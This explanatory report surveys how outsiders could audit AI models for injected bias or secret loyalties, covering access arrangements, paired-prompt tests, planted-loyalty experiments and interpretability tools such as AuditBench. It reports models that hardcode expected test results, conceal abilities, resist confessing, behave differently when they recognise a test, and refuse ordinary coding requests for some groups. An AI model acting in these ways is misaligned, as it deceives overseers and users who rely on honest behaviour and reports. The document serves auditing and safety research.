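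Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights. According to *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, the training procedure reveals more intellectual property than the data, the architecture or the trained model. But that procedure is also where an auditor would look for evidence of intent.

Apollo Research distinguishes "diffuse" secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" secrets, which fit in a few sentences. Training data is diffuse because a competitor would gain little from a hundred examples but a great deal from the whole collection. Concentrated secrets include algorithmic details, the model's architecture and the source of its reinforcement-learning data. A developer can protect diffuse secrets by limiting how much data an auditor can take away. An auditor can remember a concentrated secret after reading it, so the standard protection is a non-disclosure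 agreement.

Evidence of injected bias may be small, perhaps one grading instruction or a few hundred examples, so a limit on how much data an auditor can export need not prevent them from reporting it. But the auditor may have to learn compact but valuable secrets to understand the evidence. For instance, Apollo Research says an assessor would need to know the training objective, important settings and what the developer does with bad attempts to make sense of reinforcement-learning records.

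In response to the worry that auditors could leak a developer's secrets, Casper and colleagues point out that its employees already know them and that AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They think safeguards could make the risk from auditors similar to the risk from staff, or even lower. They are less sure that, without new legal structures, companies could enforce confidentiality as firmly against auditors as against employees.

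### Ways to grant limited access

One safeguard is to require auditors to work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, describes a stricter arrangement at the US government's statistical research centres. Researchers enter without electronics, write their analysis on a secure computer and leave without the results. Staff review the code, run it and send out what they approve. OpenMined considers such visits costly and hard to scale. Visits suit document review and interviews because an auditor can follow up an odd detail immediately. If the developer's own staff run the analysis, the auditor has to trust them to return the true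 result.

The auditor can also work on machines the developer controls, with a cap on how much data can leave. Apollo Research recommends this arrangement for diffuse secrets. A cap of ten megabytes a day, for example, would be ample for notes, statistics and a few incriminating examples, but copying one terabyte of weights would take about 274 years. Size is an imperfect guide to what is safe to export. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights might be harmless, while certain calculations involving weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure for developers to contest particular requests. Whoever controls the machines may also be able to watch the audit. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests.

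Some methods let an auditor learn about data without seeing it. With OpenMined's PySyft software, the auditor receives a fake dataset with the same structure as the real one and writes a program to analyse it. If the developer approves the program, it runs on the real data and the auditor receives the results. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders could investigate a non-public training dataset this way. Apollo Research proposes a similar method in which the assessor writes instructions for an AI grader, and the developer runs the grader over its training data and reports the scores. Apollo expects that assessors will need to see some raw data to write good instructions, and suggests returning only the highest-scoring examples. These methods work best when the developer is honest, because a dishonest developer could reject a program that would reveal what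 it wants to hide.

To reduce this dependence on trust, the developer and auditor can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip, so that anyone can encrypt data that only this chip can decrypt. The chip also produces a hash, a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything confidential, each side checks that the hash matches the program they agreed on. The auditor's tests then run on the developer's model inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

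In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried double-blind evaluation with public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it without seeing the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither their prompts nor the model's responses. Hiding the prompts from the developer keeps confidential test questions out of future training data. The trial still gave the evaluators only black-box access, since they learned nothing about the weights or how Google had trained them.

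Enclaves could in principle also run an auditor's program over training data or weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves, mentions several known attacks on the technology. It also reports that the enclave feature on Nvidia's H100 chips could not yet span several chips, which limits the size of the model that can be audited this way. An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the data it processed was the data the developer used for training.

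### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each level combines a depth of access, a duration and a set of methods, and includes the access granted at lower levels. The readiness estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated readiness |
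|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with token probabilities and written reasoning; safety filters on or off; company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
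| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; parts of the training data; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; breaches of policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
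| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The labels don't map exactly onto the four kinds of access. For example, AAL-1 already includes token probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would call grey-box access. The later dates depended on significant investment beginning soon. In July 2026 Apollo Research was still proposing small pilots to let outsiders inspect post-training data, so early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3. Costs rise from a few hundred thousand dollars for an AAL-1 audit to perhaps several million a year for the top two levels.

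The most important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors may detect mistakes and unintentional misstatements but are less likely to detect fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

At AAL-3, auditors can look wherever they like. They can also use compute accounting to find large unreported training runs, by comparing the computing power a company has with the work it has reported. Brundage and colleagues still say that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. They intend AAL-4 for such cases and compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty.

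Injected bias is always concealed from users, but the company is not always being deceptive. An AAL-2 audit could be enough to find bias that an employee added without permission. If the company's leaders ordered it, auditors probably need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

### One claim at each level

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for safety and security risks and don't discuss the claim that nobody trained a particular model to favour its owner. But their lists of access and methods indicate what auditors could honestly conclude about it.

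At AAL-1, the auditors could put matching questions about the owner and its rivals to several versions of the model, compare the probabilities of favourable answers, and switch off filters to see whether the answers changed. If they found no favouritism, they could say so only for the questions they asked and the versions they received. They could report the company's written statement that no such training took place, but they couldn't vouch for it because they would have very little evidence about the training itself. If they found clear favouritism, that finding could be solid, but they still couldn't say whether anyone had intended it.

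AAL-2 auditors could read some of the training data, logs and decision records, and interview people from different departments. They could also compare statistical signatures to check that users were getting the model they had tested. If they found nothing, they could say that the material they examined contained no example, reward or instruction favouring the owner, and that the staff they interviewed reported none. How reassuring this is depends on the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 3.7 million conversations used to train Apertus had taught it to praise its makers. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would miss all of them about 58% of the time. Searching the full dataset for the makers' names would work much better, at least against a crude slant, but AAL-2 auditors receive only part of it.

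At AAL-3, auditors could search all the training data, examine the reward models and weights, and read relevant internal messages. If they found nothing, they could say it was highly likely that nobody had trained the model to favour its owner, provided that their monitoring had worked. However, they could miss a small, unrecorded training run. Brundage and colleagues' sample AAL-3 conclusion rules out undisclosed runs only above an agreed size, and a slant may need very little training. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. An executive might make a model favour the company with just as little training. Auditors could detect this by comparing the released weights with the last recorded checkpoint, as long as they had the same weights that users were getting.

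AAL-4 should close most of this gap, because tamper-evident logs and hardware checks would expose even fairly small training runs hidden by a company determined to cheat. The auditors could then say that they had seen essentially all of the model's training and found nothing in it designed to favour the owner. That conclusion would still depend on their ability to recognise a slant. Thousands of grading decisions can each look reasonable but together teach a model to prefer its owner, and even a genuine log may not show why anyone made them.

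## Testing the finished model from outside

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test it for bias by asking questions and comparing the answers. This works well for finding a slant that shows up often and in places where testers think to look, but it can easily miss a rare one.

### How a paired-prompt test works

In a paired-prompt test, the tester writes two prompts that are identical except for the party, country or company they name. If the model consistently gives better help with one than with the other, the name is probably the cause. The tester only has to judge whether the two answers are equally good, not decide what a perfect answer would be.

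CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) applies this design to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version described no customer, and the others mentioned a customer or setting irrelevant to the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers ran every combination five times, producing 250 programs per version.

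Next, someone has to score the answers, ideally without knowing which prompt produced which answer, because a scorer who knows may favour one side. CrowdStrike used a language model to rate the security of each program. A human checked 85 of the programs, and the model's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%. In its account, CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding the customer's name from the scoring model. Political essays are harder to disguise, since a scorer can usually tell which party an essay supports even if "Party A" replaces the name.

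The tester then compares the rates. With no customer described, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were, a difference of 8.2 percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance, so the tester calculates a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of answers, the 95% interval is approximately:

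(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

With 250 programs on each side, the formula gives a range of about 0.8 to 15.6 points. This range barely excludes zero, and it is rough because the formula treats the programs as unrelated when they come from only 50 tasks.

CrowdStrike also made many comparisons. If none of the 120 descriptions had an effect, about six would still appear statistically significant at the 95% level by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects the company of picking its most striking results, since it gives the 27% figure for one very specific scenario and no comparable figures for Taiwan or Hong Kong. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A tester can avoid this doubt by naming the important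 comparisons in advance, or by repeating the striking ones with new tasks.

The choice of names matters too, because CrowdStrike's list of places and groups has no obscure but politically harmless region. Tibet's result could therefore partly reflect how rarely software documentation mentions it. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Luck and obscurity are much less likely to explain that finding. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals had to come from the model itself.

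The test couldn't show why this happened. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to associate these groups with bad things, and that the worse code was an unintended result.

Testers need many answers to detect a small slant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, for example, they would need about 6,500 answers to each version of the prompt.

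### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. In October, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. The five questions differ in more than the names they use, so a difference in scores can reflect wording as well as politics.

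GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The grading covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. The test didn't cover answers that relied on web search.

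OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. Even at the overall rate, a billion answers could include up to 100,000 biased ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed in November with a more direct paired test. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the two requests for help in each pair written from opposing political viewpoints. The main score is the share of pairs in which the model answers both prompts with similar depth, engagement and evidence. The test also records how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

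| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The obvious objection is that each company chose the questions, the definition of bias and the grader, and then tested its own products. OpenAI, for example, measured its models against its own published specification. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) argues that the test's details don't match the company's talk of objectivity. Several of the five faults do concern how the model treats the user more than whether it is accurate.

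Anthropic trains Claude with rewards for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and Anthropic's test measures something close to this. In the test, Anthropic used a system prompt to ask Claude to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect this difference in set-up.

Some evidence suggests that Claude, the grader, did not simply favour Anthropic's models. Two competitors' models scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own. When GPT-5 graded some of the same answers, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement doesn't prove that the grades were accurate, since the two models could share a blind spot. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's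 *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It also acknowledged that the test mostly covers American politics and assesses only one reply at a time. Neither company designed its test to find out whether a model favours the company that made it.

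### What happens when outsiders run the tests

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's grading procedure to test 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages. It graded 12,318 pairs of answers, one arguing for and one against something such as an environmental policy, and found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The result depended heavily on the grader. When three models from different developers graded the same pairs, they rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of them even-handed. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and the best model in Anthropic's results, so a small difference between two companies' scores means little unless the same grader produced both.

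The graders agreed much more about where the problems were. All 11 models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, and each gave more help to the side arguing in favour. Nine developers are unlikely to have separately injected the same bias, so someone looking for injected bias should focus mainly on how one model differs from the rest.

In a second experiment, Amayuelas and colleagues asked each model for passages supporting a position, opposing it and neutral on it, then measured how close the neutral ones came to either side. The prompting language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, so an English-only test could easily miss a slant that appears in Thai or Arabic. But 88% of the total variation occurred within the same model, language and topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently, so a test that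 asks each question in only one way may be measuring the effect of the wording.

The Washington Post found that ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked each model 30 questions written by academic researchers and told it to answer in no more than 30 words. He sorted the answers by hand according to whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The models answered fairly consistently when he repeated the questions, but OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results.

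For the LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5 with the same instructions and got a similar figure. Without the word limit, the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62.0%. It fell to 34.0% without any of the instructions, none of which mentioned politics, and to 15.8% when the critic also dropped questions that presented a fringe position as one party's typical view.

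The critic still found evidence of a slant. When other models looked for any preference at all, even in answers that gave both sides, they rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as leaning at least somewhat left. Someone who wanted a particular headline could get either number from the same model by choosing how to measure slant.

Results for single topics may be more useful for finding injected bias. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers to the Post, yet took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Musk's. The Decoder says this suggests deliberate intervention. A single topic chosen after seeing the results is weak evidence of that, but it would be a sensible starting point for a larger paired test.

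*Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain Danish parties when users ask how to vote.

The person asking can also affect the answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the questioner said about themselves. With no introduction, all six leaned left. On the 500 most divisive questions from one set of surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28–62 percentage points. It changed much less when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

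One explanation is that the models already assumed they were talking to someone on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked who the questioner probably was, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Models' accounts of their own reasoning aren't reliable, but introducing the questioner as an academic auditor hardly changed the answers, which fits this explanation. A tester who wants to know what answers ordinary users get should ask each question as several kinds of user. This would also help find a slant that affects only some users, such as supporters of a particular politician.

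### The arithmetic of rare triggers

All these tests look for slants that appear often. Suppose instead that a slant appears on one relevant prompt in 10,000. If *p* is the chance that a random prompt brings it out, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 30,000. In general, the *n* needed for that chance is about three divided by the rate. So if a tester sees nothing in *n* random prompts, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A clean result on 500 random prompts, the size of OpenAI's test, would rule out only rates above about 0.6%.

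One odd answer isn't enough to establish a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing the slant three times, the tester needs about 63,000 prompts. Graders also make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, 30,000 prompts will produce about 30 false alarms alongside an average of three real cases, and someone will have to tell them apart.

Repeating the same questions doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, according to Fortune (2025), researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. If those 12,000 questions were a random sample of relevant prompts, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of them would reveal a slant that one prompt in 10,000 brings out. Repeating them could, however, show when a model's answers changed.

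Random prompts are inefficient if the tester has some idea what to look for. To look for a secret loyalty, the tester can list people or organisations the model might serve and circumstances in which it might act for them. Testing 200 people or organisations in 50 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 200,000 conversations. If each cost a dollar to run and grade, the search would cost $200,000, plus the cost of staff to check the results. If chance alone flagged 5% of the 10,000 combinations, there would be 500 false leads.

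Lamerton and Roger, who propose this kind of systematic search, say trying every combination would take too much computing power even for a moderately broad list. They recommend starting with the most likely candidates. Using the 25 high-priority principals suggested in the LessWrong essay on secret loyalties would reduce the search to 25,000 conversations. But the search will fail if the true principal or condition isn't on the list.

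### A trial with planted loyalties

Nobody knows how many hidden loyalties real audits miss. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger measured this for models in which they had planted a loyalty to a particular politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in conversations designed to bring it out.

The researchers tried five fixed prompting techniques. The simplest was to ask the model whom it secretly served. Two others gave the model the opening words of a confession or of private notes to continue. Another dropped the usual chat format, and the last let the model write both sides of the conversation. The researchers collected 30 responses per model with each technique at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. An automated auditor called Petri also held 20 conversations with each model at each level.

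| What the auditor knew | Best result from a fixed technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 | No reliable difference from ordinary models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | No reliable difference |
| The activating condition, but not the politician | 0 of 30 | No reliable difference |
| The politician, but not the condition | 5 of 30 (17%) | Little or no difference |
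| Both | 10 of 30 (33%) | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, but ordinary models also produced some |

Knowing the condition but not the politician didn't help. An auditor of a commercial model would usually start at one of the first two levels, where every technique failed on every model.

The fixed techniques may be even less useful than the table suggests. Models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties, apparently to go along with the question. The model that scored the responses flagged 106 as revealing the loyalty, but only 71 did. Lamerton and Roger could throw out the other 35 because they knew the model's actual loyalty. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all 106.

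The samples were small, so finding nothing in 30 responses is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%, and the 17% result is consistent with a true rate of 7% to 34%. The largest test model was also much smaller than leading commercial models. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own, even when Petri was given full information, so some audits may have failed because the behaviour wasn't there to find. A better-resourced attacker, however, might produce a loyalty that was more reliable and equally well hidden.

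Lamerton and Roger had much more success when they looked at the training data. They gave another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from one to five. They told it nothing about the politician or the condition. When 12.5% of the training conversations were planted, five of the seven conversations rated five were planted. At 6.25%, three of five were planted, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

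An average sample would have contained about 12, six and three planted conversations respectively, so Haiku probably gave the top rating to between a third and half of them. That is enough, because an auditor needs only one clear example to start an investigation. Reading a small sample also worked without a list of suspects.

This success might not carry over to a real pipeline. The planted conversations encouraged extreme and harmful acts, which made them easy to recognise as bad training data. A conversation that gently praised the developer might look ordinary. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to evade this kind of monitoring.

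False alarms would be a problem at scale. Each sample of 100 included two innocent conversations that received the top rating. At that rate, the 3.7 million text conversations used to train Apertus would produce about 74,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read. The auditor would need a second, more careful filter, or at least some idea of what the planted material was about.

### When the model recognises the test

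Even 30,000 questions show only how a model answers in a test, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with ordinary users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

Models sometimes say that they suspect a test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment, and once suggested that the tester might be exploring how it handled political topics. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a figure of about 9% for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, in one alignment evaluation. These figures count only suspicions that a model stated.

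It is less clear how often recognizing a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, recorded whether each model's visible reasoning mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned one, compared with 39% when it didn't. The other two models with published weights showed the same pattern. Suspecting a test may have made the models more careful, but blatantly dangerous tasks may also look more like tests and be easier to refuse. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and acted unsafely anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

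Experiments that directly manipulate whether models recognise a test also have conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most a small effect on models' answers. Even so, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and says that readers should consider such results alongside the findings on test recognition.

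Paired prompts only partly protect against a model recognising that it is being tested. If recognition made the model equally cautious towards both parties, the comparison between them might still be valid. But a model that recognises a test of fairness could treat both sides fairly only during the test. Political questionnaires are especially easy to recognise, and many of the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study cited the multiple-choice format as a clue that a researcher was asking.

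Testers can make their prompts look more like ordinary requests, but real conversations are the best material because nobody in them is testing the model. OpenAI could grade a sample because it has the logs, but an outside auditor would have to ask for them.

The developer can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, since its answers may not reveal this. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

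## Examining weights and activations

An auditor with white-box access can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, but the hard part is interpreting them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token. A planted bias must change some of these activations to change an answer, and it may leave traces in them even when the answers look normal.

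### Reading and altering activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Casper and colleagues suggest using one to test for pandering. An auditor could also train a probe to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. If it signals deception whenever users ask about one company, the auditor has a reason to investigate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when test models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning they would rank a random bad case above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. But an auditor has to run the probe on an input that triggers the behaviour, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, consider it unrealistic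 to expect auditors to have such inputs. A probe can also mislead auditors by detecting something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples, such as the topic.

A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation down into a few "features" from a large learned list. Each feature has a label, usually written by another model, that describes the text in which it is active. A feature for a political party would be suspicious if it were active when nobody had mentioned politics, but it might not cause anything the model does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. An auditor should therefore turn a suspicious feature off and see whether the behaviour stops. Qin, Hua and colleagues used autoencoders and steering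 to work out what triggered a backdoor when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

Other tools translate activations into words. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models trained together, one to describe an activation and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) says that auditors commonly use these tools before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An auditor looking for injected bias might similarly find references to pleasing the owner in a conversation about something else.

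These descriptions often contain invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing made them more accurate with a short final round of training that rewarded true statements, but a longer round made them vague. Running the tool on every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute. The tool may also just paraphrase the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of positions, so the tool wasn't simply copying, though the hints may have helped it guess.

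Auditors can also change activations while the model runs. To steer a model towards honesty, they calculate how its activations differ between honest and dishonest answers, then add that difference to its activations as it answers new questions. Steering might produce an admission of a preference the model normally denies, but it might also produce a false confession. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that steering models this way often produced confessions to misalignment the models did not have.

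### Retraining a model to describe itself

An auditor who has permission to retrain a copy of a model can try to make it describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small add-on that caused each version to describe its own. They then attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on. When questioned, a replica of the test model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. It never mentioned the hidden objective that connected the behaviours.

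A positive result is a plain description that the auditor can test, but many of these descriptions are false. A model with none of the behaviours used to train the add-on still tends to produce a description of one of them. In one comparison, 33.0% of responses from two models that were concealing their abilities described such concealment, as did 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours.

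The add-on is also less sensitive to behaviours that were already in the model the researchers built it from. Two planted behaviours appeared in 22% and 26% of reports when the researchers added them afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when the model had them from the start. An auditor could easily miss the slant if they build the add-on from a checkpoint that already has it.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

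To compare tools like these, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of the behaviours would count as injected bias, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from example conversations. One model in each pair had stronger training against confessing.

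An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
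| Many varied situations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions with the opening of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write 20 or 100 prompts at a time. None requires access to the weights, but all require more control over conversation format than an ordinary chatbot user has.

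The researchers also tested five tools that use the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems most likely to produce. On models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

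Results for individual behaviours could differ greatly from these averages. In one group of models, the unaided investigator found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the prompt-generating tools each raised it to 15. The hardest models to investigate were those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On these, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with no tool, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

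Even the best figures may overstate the investigator's ability. It could get nine of its ten guesses wrong and still succeed, whereas a real auditor would have to check all ten. Every model also had something to find, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a problem in a model that has none.

### Why good evidence did not always help

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", and their transcripts suggest three reasons for it.

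Investigators often didn't use the tools, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where they could ask a model to continue text outside the chat format, they never did. When they could supply the start of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. Generating the prompts automatically removed much of this problem.

Tools could also distract investigators. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without the summaries. In half of the runs with summaries, they asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

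Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence for a behaviour you already suspect than to guess the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

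### Whether auditors still need white-box access

AuditBench can be read as evidence that white-box access isn't worth the risk of leaks, because the best tools worked without it and the internal tools made some audits worse. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide further support for this reading in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected surprising behaviours that nobody had planted and asked an AI predictor whether a particular edit to the prompt would change them. The predictor did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than it did from reading the conversation alone.

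The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who wants to know why a model praised its owner needs that link. However, Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter activations or prompts, and a real auditor with white-box access could alter both.

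The other reading is that AuditBench tested early tools with a weak investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Apart from steering, the internal tools gave it fixed results from 50 generic prompts, so it couldn't use them to investigate a subject that looked suspicious. The best prompting tools did accept hints about what to look for.

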